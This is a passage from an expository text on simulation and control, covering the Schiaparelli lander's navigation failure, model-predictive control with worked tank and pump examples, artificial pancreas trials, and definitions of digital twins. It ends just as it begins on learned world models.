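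The engineers had believed the gyroscope unit would signal saturation for only 15 milliseconds at a time. At 187.5° per second, that would have added less than 3° to the estimated rotation, and the investigators thought the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The radar came on at 14:46:19 and worked properly. But the software's false attitude estimate had the lander tilted by 165°, and the cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a measured distance of 5 km becomes an altitude of −4.8 km. The software compared the radar results with its inertial estimate, and they disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had considered only radar faults as a cause of disagreement, and the lander could not land without the radar. So when the time allowed for the disagreement ran out, the software used the radar readings anyway, together with the false attitude. It did not check that the altitude was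 above the ground.

The software then responded as it would for a lander very close to the ground. At 14:46:49 it released the parachute because the estimated altitude was below the limit for doing so. The thrusters fired two seconds later. They were programmed to switch off when the lander's energy, a combination of its height and speed, fell below a threshold, and the huge negative height estimate put the energy far below it. The thrusters therefore stopped after three seconds, whereas ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned burn as 30. The software also activated the systems meant for the ground. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, and it fell for 34 seconds before hitting the surface at roughly 150 m/s.

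The inquiry found no fault in the gyroscopes, and the software worked as specified. Part of the problem was a different simulation, which engineers on Earth had used to design the descent. Its parachute model left out the rapid changes in canopy area that occur at supersonic speeds, so it predicted much gentler swings than the lander experienced. Some runs still showed rotation rates above 150° per second, but nobody followed them up with a worst-case analysis. NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights had also given reason to expect violent motion.

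The lander's radar data also contradicted its estimate of its orientation, because a craft pointing its radar at the sky could hardly have received echoes from the ground. Using only the ranges from the radar's four beams, Aboudan and colleagues calculated that at 14:46:38 the lander was 4,756 m above the ground and tilted by about 5°. The inquiry noted that software could have calculated the tilt from the radar in this way, and believed that a soft landing might still have been possible.

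Aboudan and colleagues then reconstructed the whole descent with an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations, followed by a backward pass through the data. For the opening of the parachute, they raised the assumed error of the saturated gyroscope a thousandfold so that the filter gave its readings very little weight. The result agreed with the radar distances to within 150 m. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that better software would have saved the lander, because the team had replaced the saturated readings with a plausible curve and chosen the starting conditions partly to fit the radar. The backward pass also needs later data, which a lander in flight does not have.

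The lander's north–south position in the reconstruction is a clear example of an unobservable quantity. The uncertainty in altitude fell from 7.8 km when the front shield came off, before the filter had any radar data, to 39 m at the end of the record. Over the same 40 seconds, the uncertainty in north–south position grew from 7.7 to 10.6 km. The ground there is nearly flat, so the radar distances would have been the same if the lander had been several kilometres further north.

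### What the readings change

Lakdawalla (2016), writing for the Planetary Society, said that the gyroscope problem made Schiaparelli "think it had already landed". This claims too much as a description of a mind, but the lander's software did contain a false value for its altitude. It is less obvious what made the value false. If the same line of code produced a negative altitude in a training simulator, the program would be faulty, but there would be no craft whose height it got wrong.

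Beisbart's account of simulation allows for this difference. An uncorrected model that starts at 100 m and adds 10 m every second is accurate for any vehicle that moves that way. Somebody may intend it to represent a particular vehicle, but that choice does not affect how the program runs. Once a sensor corrects the model, one vehicle's position affects the estimate. If an engineer swapped the sensor cables of two vehicles with identical filters, each filter would start tracking the other vehicle, although neither program had changed. The causal connection therefore helps determine which object the estimate is about.

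The case does not obviously settle the rest. A philosopher who agrees with Searle can reply that the engineers still supply the meaning, because they decided that one number would stand for metres above the ground and another for degrees of tilt. However, Schiaparelli's software used the altitude to determine when to drop the parachute and stop the thrusters while nobody was interpreting the number, so the number functioned as a height whatever the programmers had called it. But the engineers chose that function too, so the reply still applies to any machine that somebody designed, and the case gives no reason to suppose that the lander understood anything about altitude.

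A sensor connection does not always keep a model's estimate close to the state of the real object. The overconfident road filter had a working sensor, but with a gain of 0.01 its estimate barely responded to the vehicle's actual position. In the reconstruction of Schiaparelli's descent, radar measurements kept the altitude estimate close to the truth while the latitude estimate drifted. A model can therefore be strongly connected to its object in some states and not at all in others, and the gains show how strong the connection is in each state.

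As with the computed temperature in the house rig, even a perfectly accurate altitude would not have moved the lander by itself. A model can track a machine accurately without being able to control it, and factories use one-way data links to monitor machines in this way. Schiaparelli's software could act on its estimate of the lander's height, so an error in that estimate caused the lander to fall.

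## Model-predictive control: simulating ahead and acting on the result

Schiaparelli's software used its model to estimate where the lander was. A controller can also run a model of the plant ahead in time to predict the effects of different commands, then issue the command with the best predicted result. Engineers call this model-predictive control. The model has to run much faster than the plant so that the predictions are ready in time to act on.

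### One cycle of the controller

At each time step, the controller goes through the same cycle:

1. It estimates the current state of the plant, often with a Kalman filter.
2. From that state, it simulates how the plant would respond to possible sequences of inputs over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.
3. It selects the sequence with the lowest cost among those that respect the limits. The designer defines the cost, for example as the fuel burned plus a penalty for missing the target.
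4. It sends only the first input of that sequence to the actuator.
5. At the next step it takes a new measurement, discards the rest of the old plan and starts again.

Steps 2 and 3 form an optimisation problem. Let *x*₀ be the estimated state, *f* the plant model, *c* the cost of one step, *F* an extra cost on the last state, and *n* the horizon. The controller looks for the inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ that minimise

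*c*(*x*₁, *u*₀) + *c*(*x*₂, *u*₁) + … + *c*(*x*ₙ, *u*ₙ₋₁) + *F*(*x*ₙ)

subject to

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) and *u*min ≤ *u*ₖ ≤ *u*max at every step,

along with any limits on the states, such as a maximum temperature.

The liquid in a tank stands *x* centimetres above its target level. A pump can add or remove up to 2 cm per step, so *x*(next) = *x* + *u*, with *u* between −2 and 2. The controller chooses the plan that minimizes the sum of the squared levels over the next three steps, with no extra penalty on the final level. From *x* = 5, the best plan is −2, −2, −1. The predicted levels are 3, 1 and 0, so the sum is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10. Removing the same 5 cm in three equal parts would give 13.9.

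The controller sends the first command, −2. Some rain gets in, and the level is 3.5 instead of 3. The controller solves the problem again from 3.5 and gets −2, −1.5 and 0, with predicted levels of 1.5, 0 and 0. If it had carried out the rest of the old plan, the level would have ended at 0.5.

As with the roll autopilot, a simple box could issue the same commands, in this case by sending −*x* to the pump, limited to the range −2 to 2. Planning is more useful when the plant responds late, or when several limits apply at once and the best way to respect one depends on the others.

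A computer rarely tries every sequence. With whole-number commands from −2 to 2, the tank has 125 possible plans over three steps, but about 6 × 10¹⁶ over 24. When the model is linear and the costs are squares, the total cost forms a bowl with a single lowest point, which standard software can find directly. The calculation still includes the simulation, because every solution has to satisfy the equation that links each state to the next.

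While the software searches for a plan, the model has no connection to the pump. Most of the futures it simulates never happen. They affect the tank only because the software rejects them in favor of another plan and sends that plan's first number to the pump.

### How far ahead to look

Controlling the tank takes little foresight, but controlling an unstable plant takes more. Suppose that *x*(next) = 2*x* + *u*, so any deviation doubles at every step unless the input opposes it. Each step has a cost of *x*² + 3*u*², which penalizes input heavily. With a horizon of one step, the input that minimizes the cost from *x* = 1 is *u* = −0.5, which leaves *x* at 1.5, and the same calculation then leaves it at 2.25. Each input is optimal over its own horizon, yet the deviation grows by half at every step. The one-step controller keeps its input small now without accounting for the much larger inputs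 it will need later.

With a two-step horizon, the controller shrinks the deviation to about 0.86 of its previous size at each step. With a three-step horizon the factor is 0.55, and with an unlimited horizon it is 0.45.

The extra cost *F* can make up for a short horizon. In this example, the lowest possible total future cost from a state *x* is 9.3*x*². If the designer uses this function as the terminal cost in the one-step problem, the one-step controller sends the same commands as the controller with an unlimited horizon. *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* (2019) describes this as the ideal terminal cost, if engineers can calculate it accurately beforehand over a large enough range of states. For most nonlinear plants they have to approximate it. The same work notes that a controller without a terminal cost can also be stable, under suitable assumptions,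 if its horizon is long enough. *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for linear plants with random disturbances.

A longer horizon takes longer to compute. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that the solving time of many commercial programs grew with the cube of the number of planned moves, so doubling the plan took eight times as long. Solvers that use the problem's structure would take only twice as long. Refinery controllers run about once a minute, so they have plenty of time. A controller that tracks a missile has only a few milliseconds, so one product ignored the limits while solving and then clipped any command that exceeded them. The clipped commands obey the limits on the inputs but may no longer be the best plan.

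Limits can also leave the problem without a solution. If a storm raised the tank to 7 cm and the designer had forbidden any predicted level above 4 cm, no allowed command could bring it within the limit at the next step. Designers therefore often use soft limits, which the controller may break with a large penalty in the objective it minimizes.

### When the forecast is wrong

Because the controller starts again from a measurement at every step, it can tolerate a moderately wrong model. If the tank's pump is 20% weaker than the model assumes, the level goes from 5 to 3.4, then 1.8, then 0.36, and reaches the target slightly late.

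A steady disturbance causes a lasting error. If rain adds 0.5 cm at every step, the level settles at 0.5 cm, because the controller always predicts that removing 0.5 cm will be enough. The controller can remove this error by comparing its last prediction with the measurement, attributing the difference to an unmeasured inflow and adding that inflow to the model. The next command is −1, and the level returns to 0. Engineers at Shell's research laboratory in France used a Kalman filter to estimate such disturbances in the late 1980s.

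If the pump is much stronger than the model assumes, replanning does harm. For example, if the pump moves the level 2.5 times as far as predicted, the controller sends −1 from *x* = 1 and the level drops to −1.5. The next command takes it to 2.25, and from then on it swings between −2.75 and 2.25. Each new plan starts from the correct level but uses the same wrong estimate of the pump's strength.

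The usual remedy is a more cautious controller. If it tried to remove only half the deviation at each step, the level would go from 1 to −0.25 and then 0.06, but it would be slower than necessary whenever the model was right. Commercial controllers are made more cautious by penalising large input changes or by aiming for a gradual path to the target. Qin and Badgwell complained that the trade-off between performance and tolerance of error was "generally not very clear". Only one of the vendors they surveyed, Honeywell, used estimates of the model's uncertainty directly in the design. Engineers tested the other products by simulating them with deliberately wrong models.

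When engineers install a predictive controller, they first run it without sending its commands to the plant and compare its predictions with the plant's behavior. They then close the loop by connecting its outputs to the valves. The same program therefore begins as a model that tracks the plant and later becomes part of its control system.

### From refineries to a house in Indiana

Lee and Markus described model-predictive control in a 1967 textbook on optimal control, before industry adopted it. The controller measures the state, rapidly computes a plan, uses the first portion and repeats. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their own version in 1973. Richalet and colleagues developed another version, IDCOM, which Rawlings, in *MPC*, says was first applied the same year.

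Refineries had a financial reason to want model-predictive control. The most profitable way to run a unit is often right against a limit, such as the highest safe temperature of a furnace. If that limit is 500°C and the temperature varies by 10°C, operators have to aim for 490°C. A controller that reduces the variation to 4°C lets them aim for 496°C. Richalet's group reported that one early application, on a column that separates the products of cracked oil, gained $150,000 a year from a higher flow of the lighter product.

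By 1999, vendors had told Qin and Badgwell about more than 4,600 applications of model-predictive control, and two-thirds of those with a known industry were in refining. These figures are rough because each vendor decided what to count as one application. The largest controller, in an olefins plant, handled 603 outputs with 283 inputs. Predictive controllers in such plants usually send targets to simpler controllers, which move the valves every second.

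Heating a house is a smaller job of the same kind. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues ran a predictive controller for a month in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025). Its model of the house resembles the programmer's house equation, with added terms for heat from the sun and heat stored in the building. Every hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours to minimize a combination of electricity cost, a charge for peak power and a penalty for each degree of discomfort.

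The heat pump's thermostat accepted only temperature settings, so the controller sent it the indoor temperature that the model predicted for the next hour, rounded to half a degree. The forecast therefore came true partly because the controller had set it as the target for the house being modelled. In the laboratory rig with the simulated Sacramento house, the computed temperature was instead the target for a small chamber.

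The controller used 18.1% less heat-pump energy than a constant thermostat setting after adjustment for the weather, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 30.9%. Some of the saving may come from the cooler nights in the controller's schedule, which a cheap programmable thermostat could also provide. A second controller, which learned its model from data and kept updating it, saved 20.9%, but the occupants reported discomfort three times.

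*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) reports another home trial, which tested whether a controller could keep discomfort within a limit. The trial measured discomfort in kelvin-hours, which combine the size and duration of departures from the comfortable temperature range. The limit was an average of 0.015 kelvin-hours per step, and the average after six days in an occupied home was 0.0145.

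### The artificial pancreas

When blood glucose rises, beta cells in the pancreas release insulin to lower it. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system damages these cells, so people with the disease have to take insulin. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* estimates that 9.5 million people had the disease in 2025. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can make a person lose consciousness within hours. An artificial pancreas is a closed loop of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a controller.

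The main difficulty is delay. Insulin from a pump keeps acting for hours and cannot be removed once delivered. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unit lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre of blood) in each of the next four hours. A patient is at 200 and the target is 120, so the right dose is 2 units. A controller that uses only the current reading gives 2 units. An hour later the reading is 180, so it gives another 1.5, and an hour after that, at 145, another 0.6. By the sixth hour the patient's glucose is 35, which is dangerously low. A predictive controller includes the first dose in its simulation, forecasts 120 at the fourth hour and gives no more insulin. A designer could instead add a rule that subtracts the insulin still to act, but that rule would itself be a simple forecast.

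Blood glucose also depends on meals, exercise and the patient's sensitivity to insulin, so testing a new controller on people is risky. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator of glucose metabolism for testing controllers. Its equations track glucose through the stomach, gut and blood, along with the insulin that acts on it. The researchers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) with parameters drawn from the range found in real patients. The system also simulates the errors of particular glucose sensors and the delivery of insulin by particular pumps (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). It can simulate a day of closed-loop control in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

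In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control, though not for human trials. The University of Virginia announced that its researchers could test their artificial pancreas in people based on computer simulation alone, which it said had cut several years of development to six months. Simulation can also test dangerous situations that researchers could not ethically create in a patient. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor failures, large calibration errors and wrong estimates of the carbohydrate in a meal among the cases that a separate simulator at Cambridge can test.

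Regulators accepted a model with known faults. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the 2008 and 2013 versions gave the same glucose curve for a meal at breakfast and at dinner, although real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. A 2017 version corrected this. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was much more common in closed-loop trials than in the 2008 simulator. This error was dangerous because a controller that looked safe on virtual patients could have given real ones too much insulin.

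The simulator and the controller use models of the same kind for different jobs. Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a predictive controller on simulated patients. The controller used one model of metabolism to plan doses, and the simulator used another to calculate the patients' responses. If the two models were identical, the controller would face no model error and the test would be too easy, which is one reason to vary the virtual patients. Products for real patients use the controller's model without the simulated patient. The Cambridge algorithm, for example, is a predictive controller that runs on an Android phone. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* describes how the phone exchanges data with a commercial sensor and pump.

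*Closed-loop systems* summarises Tauschmann's 2018 trial of the Cambridge system, which enrolled 86 people aged six and over with poorly controlled diabetes. The trial randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of closed-loop control or of a pump and glucose sensor without it. Since both groups had a pump and a sensor, the trial comes close to isolating the effect of the controller. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The closed-loop group started at 52%, and closed-loop control added 10.8 percentage points compared with the other group, or about two and a half hours a day. Time below the range fell by 0.8 points, so the improvement did not come from giving more insulin and accepting more lows.

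No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin. The controller was active only 71% of the time, so the gain of 10.8 points includes many hours when it was off. The system was a hybrid, so users still had to enter their meals.

The Cambridge group later tested a version that needs no meal announcements in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis. Each spent 20 days on the closed loop and 20 on their usual insulin treatment, in random order. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that their time in range was 52.8% with the closed loop and 37.7% without it. This comparison is weaker evidence about the algorithm itself, because the closed loop also used a faster-acting insulin.

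Even good systems fall well short of normal glucose regulation. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, which pools 37 randomised trials, found that adults' glucose was in range 70.8% of the time on average, which leaves about seven hours a day out of range. Some of the products in those trials do not use predictive control.

The controller's model simulates how the patient's glucose and insulin levels change after a meal or a dose. It leaves out beta cells because they no longer do their job in type 1 diabetes. The device therefore does part of the pancreas's work by simulating the rest of the body. The model only simulates metabolism, even when connected to a real patient, whose own liver and muscles still carry it out.

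The controller in an artificial pancreas does part of a pancreas's work without needing to simulate one. It does this by adjusting the patient's insulin in response to their glucose. A faithful simulation of beta cells might even do worse, since beta cells release insulin into the blood and do not have to allow for the delay when it is delivered under the skin. The thermostat example could obscure this distinction because the code that controlled the room was also a simulation of a thermostat. The insulin itself comes from a factory, and the patient's pancreas still makes digestive enzymes.

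## Digital model, digital shadow and digital twin

The predictive controllers in the Indiana house and the artificial pancreas each run a model of one house or patient, correct it with readings and act on the result. Many engineers would now call this a digital twin. The term came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, according to *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US National Academies. The chapter also describes model-predictive control as an older method that already joined a model and data in a two-way loop. *Demystifying Digital Twin Buzzword* (2023) counts fewer than 100 publications a year on digital twins until 2018 and describes the growth in publications as exponential.

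A popular test defines a digital twin by the data links between the model and the machine, although the word "twin" suggests that the two are alike.

### One pump at three grades

In a 2018 review of research on manufacturing, Kritzinger and colleagues distinguished digital models, digital shadows and digital twins by whether data pass automatically between an object and the software that represents it. *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024) describes these categories as levels of integration. In a digital model, no data pass automatically in either direction. In a digital shadow, data pass automatically from the object to the software. In a digital twin, data also pass back automatically, so a change in the software changes the object. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a car as an example. Its computer-aided design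 is a digital model, and the dashboard display of its speed and mileage is a digital shadow.

Consider an invented pump that lifts water 18 m from a river to a town's tank. The pump pushes less hard as more water flows through it, and the pipe resists more. Engineers measure both effects as head, the height of water that the pressure could support. With *H* for head in metres, *Q* for flow in litres per second and *n* for the pump's speed as a fraction of full speed, suppose that

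pump: *H* = 50*n*² − 0.05*Q*²

pipe: *H* = 18 + 0.03*Q*².

The flow settles where the two heads are equal, which gives

50*n*² = 18 + 0.08*Q*².

An engineer who types these equations into a computer has a digital model. It predicts 20 litres per second at full speed and 15 at 85% of full speed. She can use it to choose a pump before the town buys one, or to try out a wider pipe. But after two years the pump's impeller, the rotating part that drives the water, has worn, and the 50 in the equation should be 45. At 85% speed the real pump now delivers about 13.5 litres per second, while the model still predicts 15.

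Now a flow meter and a speed sensor send their readings to the software every minute, which makes it a digital shadow. The software can work out the worn pump's coefficient from the readings:

(18 + 0.08 × 13.5²)/0.85² ≈ 45.

It can also forecast when the pump will become too worn to deliver 15 litres per second at full speed. That flow requires a coefficient of at least 36, and at the present rate of wear the coefficient will fall to 36 in a little over three and a half years. A technician reads this forecast on a screen and decides whether to raise the speed or order a new impeller.

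In a digital twin, the software makes the adjustment. It solves 45*n*² = 36, gets a speed of 89%, and sends that number to the motor. The flow returns to 15 litres per second, perhaps before anyone notices the wear.

A digital model, digital shadow and digital twin can all use the same equations. In Kritzinger's terms, engineers turn a digital shadow into a digital twin when they connect a predictive controller's outputs to the valves after a trial run alongside the plant. This connection does not make the model more accurate.

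*An Expert Survey on Models and Digital Twins* (2025) reports that Kritzinger and colleagues found many so-called twins that lacked automatic data exchange in both directions and often worked as models or shadows. *Digital Twin* (2019), a review that also covered healthcare and smart cities, therefore recorded both the grade claimed in each publication and the grade its description supported. A shadow may be all an operator needs, since the town's technician can keep the tank full with one.

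### Does a person in the return path matter?

Kritzinger's test is easy to apply because it ignores what is inside the software. Even a simulation of every eddy in the pump is only a digital model if an engineer loads its data by hand. The thermostat code from the start of this discussion stores one temperature, updates it from a sensor on the wall and uses it to switch a furnace, so on a literal reading that single number is a digital twin of the room. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model* similarly criticizes the grades for leaving out what a twin consists of.

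The National Academies' definition requires more of the digital representation. It must mimic the structure, context and behaviour of a system, take in data from the system as it changes, be able to predict, and inform decisions. The stored temperature does not meet this definition because it cannot predict anything.

Their requirements for the return path are looser. They call two-way interaction central to a digital twin, but they allow automated processes, people or both to carry the information. A person may even make the main decision, using the twin for support. The loop may also be slow. Their examples include engineers updating the model of an aircraft engine after each flight to plan maintenance, and doctors updating the model of a cancer patient after each scan to plan treatment.

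| Arrangement | Kritzinger's grade | Twin for the National Academies? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's single calculation | Digital model | No |
| Live pump model; technician sets the speed | Digital shadow | Yes |
| Live pump model sets the speed | Digital twin | Yes |
| Thermostat code with one stored temperature | Digital twin, read literally | No |

The definitions disagree about whether a system that relies on a technician counts as a digital twin. The difference may matter little to the town, since the motor runs at 89% whether or not a technician sets it. But a technician can refuse a suggestion that looks absurd, and as long as she can, she controls the pump. To find out whether a simulation can itself control something, we have to look at systems that meet Kritzinger's stricter definition.

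The Indiana controller and the Cambridge artificial pancreas both met the definition of a digital twin, since nobody had to approve each setting or dose, although the pancreas's users still entered their meals. Their trials are good evidence that the loops worked, but much weaker evidence that the models closely matched the real systems, because such controllers can do well with a rough model. Refineries were also running such loops decades before anyone called them twins.

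The looser definition also covers twins that have no effect on the thing they model. The National Academies count a return path that changes only the sensors, and they list the global atmosphere among the things that might have a digital twin. For example, a weather model could take in readings from a storm and send a research aircraft to wherever its forecast is least certain. Data would flow both ways, and the model would affect the world by moving the aircraft, but it would not affect the storm. This twin is consistent with Searle's argument, because the simulated rainstorm still leaves no one wet.

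### How twins fail

A two-way link can carry errors into the plant. Suppose the pump's data link breaks and the software keeps using the last reading, 15 litres per second. If weeds then clog the intake and the flow drops to 9, the screen still shows 15, just as it would if the pump were running steadily. This failure is easy to detect, because each reading can include the time it was taken and the software can reject old ones.

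Slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose the flow meter gradually comes to read 10% too low. The twin raises the pump's speed until the meter shows 15 litres per second again, but the real flow is then 16.7 and the pump is running at about 95% speed. The software attributes the whole discrepancy to wear and revises the coefficient from 45 to about 40. The screen now shows the flow on target and the impeller badly worn, and both are wrong. The town might replace an impeller that had years of use left.

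This is the same observability problem that came up with state observers. A single flow meter can't distinguish a worn pump from a faulty meter, because both produce the same readings. A pressure gauge at the pump could, because it would show a head of 26.3 m, whereas the model predicts 24.8 m at 15 litres per second.

An intruder could also cause this error on purpose. Reducing the meter's signal by 10% would make the pump run too fast, without any tampering with the pump or the software. The extra gauge is less help here, because two instruments that fail by accident will rarely agree on the same false flow, but an intruder who controls both signals can make them agree. Tampering does not require access to the cables either. In his lecture *For a General Theory of Simulations*, the design theorist Bratton (2024) suggests that people could walk back and forth across a road so that a model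 registers heavy traffic. He expects people to do this politically, feeding a model contrived data so that it steers towards the outcome they prefer.

A twin can also be accurate where engineers tested it and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose they had measured the new pump at 85% and 100% speed and drawn a straight line through the two results. If the town then needed 5 litres per second at night, the line would give a speed of about 55%, when the right speed is 63%. Below 60%, this pump can't lift water 18 m, so a valve in the pipe closes and the pump churns the same trapped water, which heats up. The National Academies warn that a machine may reach states over its lifetime that are far from those its engineers considered when they first checked the model, and that a major change to the machine may require a substantially new model. They recommend repeating the checks as the machine, the sensors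 and the software change, and attaching a level of confidence to each prediction.

They add that the interaction itself may create new instabilities. They are concerned with nonlinear coupling among the parts of a twin, but two twins acting on one plant can also cause oscillations when their effects simply add. For example, suppose two pumps feed a main, and each has its own twin set to hold the total flow at 30 litres per second. If the total falls to 28, each twin adds 2. Either correction alone would restore the total to 30, but together they raise it to 32. Each twin then subtracts 2, and the total returns to 28.

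Even a link that works as designed can carry a false reading, as Schiaparelli's did when its gyroscope saturated.

### Steering and the choice of a target

Somebody had to choose the pump twin's target of 15 litres per second, since no sensor could have supplied it. The philosophers Korenhof, Blok and Kloppenburg (2021) build their account of digital twins around this kind of choice in *Steering Representations*. They found five common features in researchers' definitions: a twin is supposed to represent its object in real time, do so with high fidelity, predict, prescribe and feed back. They argue that prescription and feedback do not fit the usual description of a twin as a realistic copy, because they direct the object. They conclude that a digital twin is a steering technique, in which the representation is only one part alongside a goal, a prescription and an action.

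Their argument concerns how the representation is made. Optimising a maize field requires some idea of good maize, which might mean a higher yield, a better taste or a deeper yellow. That idea determines which variables the designers measure, so the model contains a norm before any data arrive. Variables they leave out have no influence on the steering. A twin of a pig farm can record food and weight gain more easily than how the pigs feel. A twin meant to preserve a forest may push an unrecorded species towards extinction while it optimises the rest.

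Part of this applies to any model, as Korenhof and colleagues acknowledge. A paper map also leaves things out and reflects somebody's purposes. The loop makes the omissions matter more, because the forest changes to suit the model. Korenhof and colleagues worry that the forest and the model may then become more alike for the wrong reason. If the pump's model wrongly predicts damaging vibration at 70% speed, for example, the twin will avoid that speed and never get a reading that could correct the prediction. Its record will still look excellent, because the pump behaves as forecast at every speed the twin does use.

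They examined how academic articles describe digital twins, starting with the most cited and most recent, but did not study twins in use. Their account therefore shows an inconsistency in the concept, but not how often it affects farms or factories. They also accept feedback through human decisions, so they include the European Union's Destination Earth project, a planned digital twin of the planet to help with environmental policy. Under Kritzinger's test, it would be a digital shadow if its results reached the planet only through legislation. Dawkins and Kitchin (2025), in *Urban digital twins*, apply the idea of a steering representation to city planning. They think it can do without the usual metaphors, and they want residents to take part in the steering.

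### Simulations that change what they simulate

Bratton calls any simulation recursive if it directly and automatically affects what it simulates. A change in the object updates the simulation, and a change in the simulation affects the object "in the same way". He compares this with Oedipus, who fulfilled a prophecy because he heard it and acted on it, and with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's description of financial models as an engine, not a camera.

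The phrase "in the same way" fits only some changes. If someone raises the pump twin's target from 15 to 16 litres per second, the real flow also rises to 16. But if someone lowers the twin's figure for the present flow, the software speeds up the pump to correct the apparent shortfall, and the real flow rises. The drifting meter had the same effect. A controller moves the plant towards its target, so a wrong estimate of the plant's state tends to push the plant away from that estimate.

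Bratton calls simulations reflexive when they lead people to fulfil or prevent the future they predict. An insurer's forecast of risk helps bring about the future it describes because it determines what the insurer allows today. Simulations of the climate in 2050 are supposed to move people to prevent what they show. In both cases the effect depends on people understanding the forecast, whereas the pump's twin works without anyone needing to understand it. Bratton classes both kinds of effect as recursion, direct and indirect, which suits a general theory but hides the difference that Kritzinger's top grade marks.

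A third account, *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026), classifies twins partly by how tightly they are coupled to their targets. Under loose coupling, as in a digital shadow, the twin and its target exchange data occasionally. Under tight coupling, data flow continuously both ways, but the two remain distinguishable. Under what the paper calls constitutive coupling, they form a new system with properties that neither has alone, and a change in one alters "what the other component is, not just what it does".

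Burr and colleagues hold that physical systems exist independently of anyone's representations, so they do not take this to mean that enough coupling turns a model into the thing modelled, such as software into a pump. On their view, measurement and control bring about the system as a technical object, with particular measurable properties and targets. A navigation service could be an example. If it rates roads by how fast its own users travel on them, and sends drivers to the roads it rates highly, the ratings partly create the traffic that they report. The service has then produced the category "highly rated road", although the road itself exists independently of the service.

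The combined system can have a new property. The pump with its twin holds 15 litres per second as the impeller wears, which neither the pump nor the software would do alone. A room with a thermostat likewise holds 65°F, and no one concludes that the thermostat has become part room. In both cases the new property comes from closing the loop, which does not require the controller to resemble the plant or to be one.

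### What the word "twin" adds

Korenhof and colleagues conclude that a digital twin is not a twin. They object that the word implies the two are the same, although the representation leaves out most of its object. In their view, it also wrongly implies that the two are equal, although one steers the other. They quote the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who says that a simulation of flowing air is "neither windy nor wet in itself". This difference is useful to engineers, who can run a thousand copies of a pump model overnight without moving any water.

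Some definitions do imply sameness. Grieves and Vickers, in a 2017 article that Korenhof and colleagues quote, wrote that at its best a digital twin would yield any information one could get by inspecting the product itself. A two-way link doesn't provide all that information. The pump's twin has a flow, a speed and one number for wear, so it would never reveal a crack in the casing that hadn't yet affected the flow. The National Academies set a more modest standard, asking that a model be fit for its purpose and accepting simplified ones. On that reading, "twin" is a loose but largely acceptable metaphor for a model that stays matched to one individual machine.

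The word "twin" can still mislead people who manage the machine through the screen. Korenhof and colleagues imagine a dairy farmer who runs the herd from a digital twin and visits the cows only to check that they match it. The word may also suggest that the software could take over if the machine failed, as Daniel Dennett's fictional computer copy of a brain can take over from the brain, or as simulated neurons wired into nerve tissue can do some of the work of real ones. The pump's twin could not do this, and if the motor burned out, the software might go on calculating a flow of 15 litres per second until the tank was empty.

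## Learned world models and planning in imagination

Only one number in the pump's digital twin was estimated from its readings, the coefficient that fell as the impeller wore. An engineer had written the rest of the model from physics. For many tasks, nobody can write such equations. For example, no compact formula gives the next camera image when a robot closes its gripper on a cup. Researchers therefore train the whole forward model, which predicts what a command will do in the current state, from data. They call the result a world model.

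Most work on world models belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. A state's value is the return the agent can expect from that state. Model-free methods learn only from real trials, which are slow and can break a robot. Model-based methods also learn a model of the environment and use it to simulate trials.

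### Fitting a model to records

The tank from the section on predictive control shows the idea on a small scale. Suppose nobody knows how strong the pump is. The program has two records: a command of −2 took the level from 5 cm to 3.4 cm, and a second command of −2 took it from 3.4 cm to 1.8 cm. It assumes that *x*(next) = *ax* + *bu*, and solving for the two records gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8. The program has found, without using any physics, that the pump is 20% weaker than its label. Two records were enough only because somebody had supplied the form of the equation. A neural network starts with almost no assumptions about form, so it needs far more data.

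A learned model, like any fitted model, is reliable only near its data. Its variables also differ from those in an engineer's model. In a flight model, an engineer decides that *p* stands for the aircraft's roll rate, but a camera image contains far too many numbers to treat this way. The network instead compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and no one decides in advance what each entry stands for.

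### One cycle of Dreamer

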